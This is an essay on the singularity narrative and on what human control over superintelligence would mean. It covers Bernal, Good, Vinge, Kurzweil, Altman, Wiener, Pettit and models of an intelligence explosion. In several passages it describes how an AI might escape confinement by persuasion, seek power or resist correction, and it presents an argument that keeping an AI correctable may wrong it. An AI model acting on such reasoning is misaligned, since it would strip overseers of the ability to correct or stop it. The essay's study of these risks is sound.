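# Merging with AI and the end of work: what the singularity story assumes about human control, and what its critics say

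## The story of the singularity, and who has told it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence drives change faster than humans can follow. A few mathematicians, roboticists and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it with a bestseller in 2005. Some of these people feared the singularity and others looked forward to it. In 2026 several well-known technology executives announced that it had begun.

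The popular version of the story joins four claims:

1. Superintelligence is coming, and nobody can stop it.
2. It will do the work that people now do for a living.
3. Humans will merge with it.
4. Because they merge with it, humans will stay in control.

Superintelligence means a machine or system of machines far better than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Merger can mean any close joining of human and machine thinking, from daily reliance on a chatbot to "uploading", which is running a person's mind on a computer after copying or replacing the brain. Most people who tell the singularity story mean something in between, a brain-computer interface (BCI), which connects the brain to a computer and reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims match what people intend or value. It is the main alternative to merger as an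 answer to the problem of control, since people who could rely on a machine's aims would have less reason to connect their brains to it.

The last claim depends heavily on its stated reason. Jeremy Kahn's Fortune article *Welcome to the singularity* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who co-founded the BCI company Neuralink, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both see merging with computers as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. Most of the people who first stated the other claims did not draw that conclusion, and some drew the opposite one.

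### Bernal's mechanised humans

The idea of merging with machines is the oldest part of the story, older than the electronic computer. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the British physicist J. D. Bernal imagined a physiologist who breaks his neck and must give up either his body or his life. Surgeons keep his brain alive with fresh blood and attach its nerves to apparatus that sends and receives electrical messages. Bernal then imagined this as the normal last stage of human life. People would spend their first sixty to a hundred and twenty years in the flesh, with time for dancing, poetry and love-making. Each would then undergo unpleasant surgery and emerge as a brain in a short rigid cylinder, with mechanical limbs and senses for radio waves and X-rays.

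Bernal then reasoned that if surgery could connect a nerve to a machine, it could also connect one person's brain to another's, by wire or radio. He expected linked brains to become permanent compound minds with common memories, which would continue as older members died and newer ones replaced them. A hierarchy would form, with some members looking after the others or specialising in sensing.

The superior intelligence in this account is human throughout, so Bernal did not face the problem of controlling machines. His problem was that most people would never transform. He guessed that scientists and those who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, would change themselves and leave the others behind. The rest would have peace and plenty, and would happily let more efficient people run the machinery that fed them. The rulers would use psychology and physiology to keep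 them in "perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". In one of his endings, the altered humans colonise space and run the Earth as a human zoo, so well managed that the inhabitants do not know they are in one.

Bernal saw two forces working against this. Science needs recruits and workers from the whole population, and scientists feel part of humanity and would be shocked at the idea of abandoning it. He expected both forces to weaken with time, and he put the chance of something like the whole scheme at about even. So in the first detailed picture of merger, human control already meant that some humans controlled all the others.

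### Good's last invention

The idea that machines would outthink people dates from the first computers. Alan Turing, the British mathematician and a founder of computer science, wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early arguments about the dangers of AI.

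I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, supplied a mechanism for the singularity. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make.

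Good made that conclusion conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage usually leave this condition out. Barrat takes the condition to mean that Good did not expect humans to find out for themselves how to control the machine. But people already control a docile machine to some degree, so Good's happy outcome assumes much of the control that the machine is supposed to provide.

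Good also made a version of the claim about work. In a 1962 book chapter, which Barrat quotes, he predicted that the main machines would design efficient low-grade robots, and that these robots would cause unemployment. He thought the machines would have to devise political and economic remedies for the trouble their existence caused.

Late in life, Good gave up the idea that the machine would be docile and came to believe that nobody could stop its arrival. In 1998, when he was eighty-two, a professional society of computer engineers gave him an award and asked for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Barrat obtained a copy from Good's long-time assistant. In it, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in the opening line of his 1965 paper should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to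 prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings.

### Moravec's children and Vinge's two routes

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, considered the loss of human control acceptable. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that human culture had been moving out of human bodies for centuries, into libraries and then into computers. Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he wrote, culture would no longer need people, and the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". A decade later, in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a summary of his book *Robot*, he expected robots to match human intelligence in less than fifty years and thought that humans could arrange a comfortable retirement before fading away.

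It is not always clear whether Moravec was describing replacement or merger, and he seems to have thought the difference depended on the observer. In the abstract of his paper *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he writes that humanity will have produced a worthy successor or transformed itself, depending on one's point of view.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the word "singularity" into general use. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. To be less vague than earlier forecasters, he added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He took the word from the mathematician Stan Ulam, who recalled John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, talking in the 1950s about an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann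 apparently meant ordinary technical progress, but Vinge used the word more narrowly for the creation of minds greater than human ones, after which he expected existing ways of predicting the future to stop working.

Vinge listed four ways this might happen: a computer "wakes up", a large network wakes up together with its users, the link between human and computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists improve the brain itself. The rest of the essay mostly contrasted artificial intelligence with what he called intelligence amplification, which covers everything that makes humans with machines cleverer than humans alone. He thought amplification was already well under way, though nobody called it that, and was probably the easier route because it starts from a mind that already works. His proposed projects included chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers,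 network access away from a desk, and direct links between nerves and silicon.

He wrote only briefly about work. He expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to an ever smaller elite and finally fulfilling the old predictions of mass technological unemployment. He was firm that no one could stop the process, because every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets there first.

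Vinge's sharpest disagreement with the popular story was about control. He complained that Good had passed over the most disturbing consequence of his own argument, which was that the machine he described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge considered two ways of keeping it a tool and rejected both. The first, proposed by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, was to confine the machine and use only its answers. Vinge asked readers to imagine being held prisoner by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters, and over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely find a piece of "helpful advice" that led to release. The second was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine less able than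 its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals.

Those arguments concern machines that are separate from people. Vinge started out expecting that amplifying human intelligence would yield safer approaches, but ended up sure only that it might add to the options. One reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individual humans creates a rather sinister elite. Vinge added that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch could turn out kinder than an enhanced human one. In the best future he could picture, humans become their own successors and treat the unaltered well, perhaps giving them "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Bernal had also left the unaltered majority with only the appearance of freedom, and neither writer expected merger to keep ordinary people in charge.

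Vinge allowed that the singularity might never come. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1993 might have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain. In that case, he thought, engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, and hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s. It did not. By Kurzweil's estimate, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2024 as in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. This rules out one of the signs Vinge gave that the singularity might not come, though cheaper computing does not by itself determine what will be done with it.

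### Kurzweil's happy ending

Kurzweil put merger at the centre of the story and made it the reason for optimism. His books of 1999, 2005 and 2024 give much the same picture, with growing urgency. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, conversing in text so well that nobody could tell it from a human. Computer Graphics World (2000) listed forecasts from the book, including a strong trend towards merging human thinking with machine intelligence and the end of any clear distinction between humans and computers.

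Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, places the singularity in a history of the universe divided into six epochs. The first four run from physics and chemistry through life and brains to technology. In the fifth, human technology merges with human intelligence, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads through the cosmos. A pattern he calls the law of accelerating returns drives the later stages. Each advance in information technology makes the next one easier, so progress is exponential.

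The most recent version of the story, Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), keeps the old dates. Kurzweil predicts that machines will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the 2030s, people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. The machine portion of such a mind will soon have thousands of times the capacity of the biological portion, and by 2045 people will have expanded their minds many millions of times. Kurzweil concedes that automation will hurt many workers and that humanity's survival is in question if it handles the dangers badly. But he holds that people are not ultimately competing with AI, because it will become an extension of themselves.

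That sentence is the source of the happy ending, and it departs far from Vinge. Vinge thought nobody could keep the machine as a tool. In Kurzweil's account, the machine becomes part of its user, so the question of who controls whom hardly comes up. It arguably should, because if nearly all of a person's thinking runs on rented computers, someone else owns most of that person's mind in a fairly literal sense.

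Kurzweil has also changed what he means by the singularity. MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) quotes his 2005 definition, a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In a Q&A about the 2005 book, he described the merger as only the precursor to the singularity, which comes when machines redesign themselves so quickly that unenhanced humans can no longer follow. In his 2024 book, the merger *is* the singularity. The earlier definition left open whether merged humans would keep up with machines that were redesigning themselves, while the later one assumes that they will.

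The date of 2045 also has problems. Kurzweil chose it as the year in which newly created machine intelligence would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that nothing obvious should happen at that multiple, and that the changes Kurzweil forecasts for the early 2030s already look disruptive enough to count. The science writer Sam Kean doubts the pace in The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*. Kurzweil wants to turn farming and medicine into branches of information technology, but crops take time to grow and researchers must test a drug on living bodies, however quickly a computer designs it.

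### What people mean by "singularity"

Accounts of the singularity vary, but *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for the Sapience Project, a London think tank, found that every careful account includes superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Acceleration means growth at an increasing rate in some quantity, such as computing power or economic output. Discontinuity is a break in history beyond which people cannot foresee events, as an observer cannot see past the event horizon of a black hole.

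Even so, Eden concluded that people use "singularity" for two nearly opposite scenarios. In one, superintelligence arises in machines and may become the greatest threat humans have faced. In the other, it arises in humans who have merged with their technology, and ends disease, ageing and hunger. These match Vinge's two routes, except that Vinge thought both were dangerous. Eden blames the ambiguity for much of the confusion in public debate. The ambiguity also explains how the popular story can combine the first scenario's sense of inevitability with the second's ending.

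A writer can accept some parts of the singularity story without accepting all of them. Eden cites the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence but sees no break, because on a cosmic scale the step is no more important than earlier rises in complexity. Kurzweil is harder to place because he uses the black hole as a metaphor for the limits of present human understanding, but also says that people will enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt. For those who merge with AI, there would be no such limit, or it would keep moving ahead of them.

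Altman (2025) tells the least dramatic version of the story. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post, he announced that humanity was already past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. Much of the post explains why it would not feel like much. He argued that people come to see wonders as routine and then expect them, and that an exponential curve looks vertical when you face forward and flat when you look back. "The singularity happens bit by bit," he wrote, "and the merge happens slowly". He pointed out that researchers were already using AI to speed up AI research, which he called a larval form of machines improving themselves.

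All four claims appear in the post in a softened form. Altman wrote that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but that the world will grow rich fast enough to consider new policies and people will find new things to do. He wrote that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake, and he hoped future jobs would look just as fake to people now and feel just as important to those doing them. On merging with AI, he expected some people to "plug in" to high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces and many others to go on living much as before.

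Altman left merger optional, so it could hardly be what keeps humanity in control. In the post he instead proposed solving alignment first, which he defined as a robust guarantee that AI systems learn and act towards what people collectively want over the long term. The next step would be to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, within broad limits that society sets, so that no person, company or country holds too much of it. This is quite far from the view Kahn attributes to him and from his earlier essay "The Merge" (2017). His position may have changed, or he may hold both views.

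### The declarations of 2026

Musk said in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity". Kahn reports that Altman agreed on a podcast in July and said he had been waiting for it all his life. In August Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the singularity had begun on January 1 and that they had been running the company on that basis. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, was more careful and placed humanity "in the foothills", which suggests that the singularity is approaching but has not arrived.

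They used the word "singularity" differently. Musk, as Kahn quotes him, did not define it. Altman had already described a singularity with no sharp beginning, which makes it easy to agree that one is inside it. The Collisons admitted that the term was fuzzy and perhaps overused, and their evidence was commercial. According to Kahn, the number of companies incorporating through Stripe more than doubled from January, new sign-ups rose 50 percent from the year before, and the median new customer in 2026 was earning 50 percent more than the median new customer in 2025 had at the same stage. These figures are striking for a payments company and are evidence of acceleration, but they do not show whether any machine outthinks its makers. An analysis of US census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute found a 20 percent rise in one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed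 roughly flat. The institute says this is because AI agents let one person do work that used to require employees.

Clark, borrowing from Vinge, defined the singularity as the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace that humans struggle to keep up with. Mathematics offers some evidence of this. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, which addressed more than 370 open problems. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or even years to work through and understand the proofs. Humans have therefore fallen behind in reading new mathematics, at least for now.

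The singularity cannot have begun under Kurzweil's 2024 definition, however, because nobody has yet expanded a brain with neurons in the cloud. Kurzweil expects that connection in the 2030s, and Altman mentioned that high-bandwidth BCIs might exist by about 2035. On those dates, anyone who believes that the singularity started in 2026, and that humans will keep control of it by merging with AI, must accept that people would go through most of a decade of machine-driven change before they could merge.

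## What it would mean for humans to stay in control

The last claim of the singularity story, that humans will stay in control, could be true in one sense and false in several others. The word "control" covers at least four kinds of power:

- Control of machines is the power of people to direct, correct and stop an AI system.
- Control of oneself is a person's power to form and act on aims that are their own.
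- Control by citizens is the power of ordinary people over those who own or govern the machines.
- Control over development is society's power to decide whether, when and how anyone builds superintelligence.

### How the four come apart

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers a case in which a few people control the machines and citizens have no control over those people. In it, someone builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual work a human can, and it is powerful enough to dominate humanity. It is also fully aligned, so it pursues the goals of the people who direct it, even if those goals are thoughtless or malicious. Those people could take control of humanity in whatever way they preferred. Conversely, voters might be able to throw out their government at every election and still find that no government they elect can switch the machine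 off.

People can lose control over how they think and act even when the machines work exactly as their owners intend. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, makes this argument about social media and online advertising. Companies write and adjust the algorithms that choose what people see. These algorithms shape how users think and act, but users have hardly any way to hold the companies to account. One of Hamilton's examples is a man secretly shopping for an engagement ring, who has to use a private browsing window in case advertisements for rings appear on his other devices and spoil the surprise. He has changed what he does even though nobody has interfered with him. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a more serious case, in which an algorithm has enough data about a person to pick whatever is most likely to sway that individual.

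People can also know exactly what they want but be unable to act on it. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives the example of a personal AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because its rules forbid it. If this is coercion, the paper argues, the main coercer is the person or organisation that set the rules, and the assistant only passes on their decision. A dissident in a police state is in a different position, with firm aims of her own but no power over the people who govern her.

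Control over development is easy to lose without noticing. Müller observes that societies have usually tried to steer technologies such as cars, plastics and nuclear power only after those technologies had done some damage. Drivers could control their own cars without having any say in whether planners rebuilt cities around the car. A society that controls development could also decide to switch on machines that it then can't control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that switching on a superintelligence before solving alignment is irreversible, because nobody could afterwards regain control of it or change its goals. If that is right, even a free and careful public decision to go ahead could leave the public unable to make any further decisions about AI.

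### Wiener's intelligent slave

Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued early on that human control of machines would not last. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His evidence was an IBM checkers program that adjusted its own strategy by studying past games and, after ten to twenty hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed it.

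Wiener compared the problem to slavery, which he thought was self-contradictory as well as cruel. The argument has four premises:

1. People want a slave, or a machine, to be intelligent, because it has to help them with their tasks.
2. They also want it to be subservient.
3. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."
4. Machines are becoming more efficient and working at a higher psychological level.

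He concluded that the dominance of machines over people, which the novelist Samuel Butler had predicted in the nineteenth century, was coming nearer.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third premise, which Wiener supported with a single illustration. He wrote that a clever Greek philosopher who was the slave of a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes. The slave might have had wishes of his own and the wit to pursue them. Or he might have been perfectly loyal and still ended up in charge, because the master relied on advice he couldn't judge. Wiener did not separate these two cases, and the usual replies deal mainly with the disloyal slave.

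Arthur Samuel, the engineer who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal four months later. In a passage reproduced on Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. This is a fair objection to talk of rebellious machines, but a program can carry out its programmer's intentions and still do things the programmer did not foresee and would not have wanted.

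A better reply is that a capable system could want to be corrected. The Greek had his own aims before anyone enslaved him, whereas a machine gets its aims from its designers, if they do their job well. Intelligence helps a machine reach its aims but doesn't by itself determine them. If one of those aims is to stay open to correction, a more intelligent machine might be better at it, since it could point out and explain its own mistakes. The philosopher Robert Sparrow doubts that a machine with fixed limits on what it can want would count as an agent, or as genuinely intelligent. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, answers that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun but are still agents.

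This reply shows that the third premise is not logically necessary, but it does not show that anyone can build such a machine. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), many writers have argued that more power, more resources and a better chance of survival would help an AI achieve almost any goal. An AI's wish to be corrected would therefore have to outweigh a standing reason to avoid correction. The paper adds that systems that do not prioritise gaining power are likely to lose influence to systems that do, much as Vinge thought competition would favour machines without rules.

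Human control also raises a moral problem. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) points out that rational agents generally need freedom to pursue their own projects and protection from arbitrary outside control to flourish. The standard approaches to safety put an AI's goals, resources and even its sense of its own worth under human control. If a machine can flourish at all, keeping it correctable may mean treating it badly, which extends Wiener's comparison with slavery in a way he did not discuss. Good's condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile does not address this problem.

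Wiener also argued that people could lose control of a machine that was willing to obey them and no cleverer than they were, because it might finish its task long before they understood how it worked. Control depends on feedback, so people need information and time as well as an off switch. Wiener compared the situation to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he falls over because he can no longer sense their position. His industrial example was a bottle factory with a program to maximise production. The owner can stop it at any time, but he goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped it six months earlier. If people cannot intervene in time, Wiener wrote, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really desire.

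This argument has aged better than the one about slaves because it doesn't depend on what machines want. Wiener also applied it in reverse to control over development. He argued that science moves so slowly that fifty years are like a day in a person's life, and that a single scientist sees only a small part of where it is going. He therefore rejected the assumption that people do best by rushing to use each new power.

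### What would count as enough control

An off switch was not enough to save the bottle factory. Diplomats and campaigners faced the same problem in the 2010s when they debated weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Many of them agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control" but had no detailed theory of what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed one.

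They argue that control requires more than a human's presence. A soldier who pushes a button whenever a light comes on plays a part in what happens, but has too little information and too few options to influence it. They set two conditions, and a system must meet both.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is what the system would do if those reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. Its answers were good, but it got them by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that has so far hit only soldiers might likewise be responding to something that merely tends to accompany soldiers.

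The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible. The same person has to meet both parts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody is in control in this case, even though nobody intends any misuse.

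These conditions are more permissive than they may sound. No one has to be at the controls when the system acts, and the reasons that count may be a legislator's instead of the user's. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic law even if its passenger is in a hurry. The people in control may also have bad goals. A commander who gains an advantage by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war has meaningful human control over it and is guilty of a crime. The theory is about control of machines, so a dictator could meet both conditions without giving citizens any power.

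The theory also helps to define control of oneself, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted it from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of when people are responsible for their own actions. A man with agoraphobia may see that someone in the street needs help and know that he ought to go, but be unable to leave the house, because his behaviour does not respond to his own reasons. A brainwashed person responds to someone else's reasons. A brain implant could in principle take away control of oneself in either way.

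### Being well treated and being in control

People can live very comfortably without having any control. What they lack is freedom from domination, a Roman idea that the philosopher Philip Pettit has worked to revive since the 1990s. On his account, one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity, even if they never do.

Isaiah Berlin held that a choice is free when every option is an open door. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close one. The slave of a kindly master may do as he likes all day, but he is not free, because he can do so only while the master lets him. Learning to like the arrangement would not make him free either. If freedom meant getting what one prefers, prisoners could free themselves by coming to enjoy prison. Pettit's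 encyclopedia entry *Republicanism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) recalls a complaint from Britain's American colonies that if London could take even a penny in tax, it could also take their last penny.

Governments also have the power to interfere, so Pettit needs to explain how anyone can be free under one. He argues that citizens must have an equal share in controlling it, through elections, courts, a free press and limits on what officials may do. He gives this control a fairly exact meaning with what he calls the tough-luck test. People who dislike a new law should have reason to think that they were unlucky this time, and no reason to suspect that a hostile or indifferent will imposed it on them.

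*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's idea to superintelligence. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if humans were lucky, the computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow replies that even pets with kind owners are still pets. He argues that the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, so it would not be enough for the machine to ask them what they wanted. Humans would keep their freedom only if the machine *could not* act against their interests, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit. He concludes that people should reconsider research if there is a real risk of it leading to superintelligence.

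An AI that ruled humans kindly would therefore be aligned but not under their control. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) likewise separates alignment from the control problem, which is whether humans could contain or deactivate a system more capable than themselves.

The philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whom Hamilton discusses, object that algorithms have no will and so cannot dominate people. Pettit's account partly supports them, since he holds that only another agent can make a choice properly unfree, while a natural obstacle limits what a person can do. But Sparks and Jayaram accept that an algorithm may transmit the will of its creators, in which case the creators dominate. And if a superintelligence had no will, people who could not stop it might not be dominated, but they would have no more control over it than they have over the weather.

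Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this must be bad, a view that is part of the case for benevolent AI rule. Luck and Sparrow disagree about how much freedom is worth, but both think humans would have less of it under such a machine.

### A pilot, a minister and a ward

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss aircraft collision-avoidance systems, which can swerve away from another aircraft in a split second. Pilots normally defer to the system in such an emergency, but they can override it. A pilot may have no time to exercise control during the swerve itself, but she exercised it earlier, when she checked the system and decided to rely on it. She shares that control with the engineers and inspectors whose work she trusted.

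As long as the override works and the pilot knows when to use it, she has given up steering but kept all four kinds of control. She still wants to land safely, and the aircraft still helps her do it. Regulators who answer to elected governments can ground it, and society can still decide whether to allow aircraft with no pilot. If the designers lock her into a system she can't check or overrule, she loses control of the machine, though the designers may still have it.

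The second case is a minister who signs orders that an AI system has drafted and that nobody in the ministry can understand. She formally decides everything, since nothing takes effect without her signature, but she has no way of telling which orders to refuse. A general with autonomous weapons could be in a similar position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, on what the general would have to judge beforehand, including the weapon's accuracy, its ability to obey the law in that place, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. They doubt that commanders will manage to make these judgments just because official procedures require it.

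The minister can halt the machine but has otherwise lost control of it. Citizens have lost control too. They can vote her out, but her successor will understand no more than she did, and nobody can give them reasons that they could challenge. Müller reports that Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, had a similar worry. He saw a fundamental problem for democracy in relying on a supposedly superior system that cannot explain its decisions. The minister still has control of herself, since no one has tampered with her aims, but she cannot tell whether what she signs serves them. Control over AI development is also lost if the pile includes budgets and licences for the next AI system.

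The final example is a rich ward whose trustee is a machine that no court can remove. It treats her kindly, manages her fortune wisely, and pays for nearly everything she asks for. However comfortable she is, she has lost all control of the machine. She has also lost some control of herself, because she can form her own aims but needs permission to act on them. Sparrow expects people in this position to start pandering to the machine, as dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them. If she comes to want only what the trustee approves of, she will lose her remaining control of herself.

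If everyone is a ward, citizens control nobody and society can no longer choose a different trustee, so all four kinds of control are at risk. Luck compares a friendly superintelligence to a parent, but concedes that children are vulnerable in ways adults are not. The case would be very different if a court had real power over the trustee. Human trustees answer to courts, and few people would call a wealthy heir with a trustee a slave.

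### Four questions for the singularity story

The ward has the easiest life of the three and the least control, so a promise that people will live well after the singularity does not answer any of these questions:

- Control of machines: could a person joined to a superintelligence notice its mistakes and stop them in time, or would that person be in the minister's position with a faster pen?
- Control of oneself: if much of a merged person's thinking ran on machines that someone else designed, whose aims would that person be acting on?
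- Control by citizens: if merged people did control the machines, what power would everyone else have over them, especially once nobody needed other people's labour?
- Control over development: if nobody can stop superintelligence, as the story's first claim has it, humans have already lost this kind of control. In what sense, then, would they be *staying* in control?

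## The claim that superintelligence cannot be stopped

People who say that nobody can stop superintelligence concede that humans do not control its development. Their promise that humans will stay in charge can then apply only to what happens after it is built.

The claim is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and that societies can do little except adapt to it. Three premises support it:

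1. People eventually build whatever the laws of physics allow.
2. Rivalry between companies and countries makes restraint unstable, because whoever holds back falls behind.
3. Progress in AI feeds on itself, so it soon becomes too fast for anyone to halt.

Altman, in *The Merge*, argued mainly from physics, Vinge from rivalry and Good from feedback. If people eventually build whatever physics allows, superintelligence will arrive some day, but that could be in ten years or three hundred. Only the arguments from rivalry and feedback give a reason to think that nobody could delay it.

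### How strong the feedback would have to be

A short equation makes the feedback premise more precise:

dI/dt = I^k

I is the intelligence of the best AI system, on a scale where it starts at 1. The left-hand side is how fast intelligence rises over time, t, in arbitrary units. The exponent k is the strength of the feedback. When intelligence doubles, the speed of improvement quadruples if k is 2, doubles if k is 1, and rises by about 41 percent if k is 1/2.

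| k | Solution | Time for first doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | I = 1/(1 − t) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 1 | I = e^t | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1/2 | I = (1 + t/2)^2 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |

With k = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and intelligence becomes infinite at t = 1. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before then, but intelligence might have grown enormously by that time. Any k above 1 makes intelligence infinite in a finite time. With k = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. With k = 1/2, intelligence grows forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At t = 10, intelligence is 36 with k = 1/2 and about 22,000 with k = 1.

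Two opposing forces determine k. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) examines in detail an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who divides the design effort that goes into improving AI by the effort each further improvement takes. If design effort rises with intelligence as I^a and difficulty as I^b, then k = a − b. Smarter machines do more research, which raises k, while harder problems lower it. Most of the dispute about an intelligence explosion is over which force is stronger, and whether it stays stronger as intelligence rises.

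Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns falls between exponential growth and an explosion, so no fixed value of k fits it exactly. *The Pace Of Progress* (The Dish, 2011) quotes him as predicting that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the then-current rate, and saying that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially. Such growth is faster than the k = 1 curve but never becomes infinite on a particular date. The "law" is extrapolated from past trends, however, and those can change. Thorstad recalls a well-known 1960 model which implied that the human population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the United Nations has projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

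The equation also has no term for human decisions. A multiplier, c, on the right-hand side could represent the chips, money and permission that AI research needs. With k = 2, the explosion then comes at t = 1/c, so halving c doubles the time until it comes, and with c at zero it never comes. Strong feedback would leave people less time to act, but it would not by itself prevent them from acting.

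### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil in 2011 with the article "The Singularity Isn't Near". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. To get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or build an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely by 2045. They were most pessimistic about understanding the brain, because of what they called the complexity brake. The more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so each step forward is harder than the last.

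Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied to Allen and Greaves within days that engineers can scan and simulate a system without understanding it. Engineers have since needed neither to scan such a system nor to understand it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes modern AI in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as mostly the product of one fairly simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of data. Allen and Greaves had listed the route that worked, building something from scratch, but underrated it.

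The idea of a brake does not depend on brains, though. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer and technologist Ramez Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be 19 percent, and all the later gains together would only double the first AI's intelligence. Growth would therefore stop, whereas with k = 1/2 it only slows. Naam chose the square by analogy with other hard computing problems, so his numbers are illustrations, not measurements.

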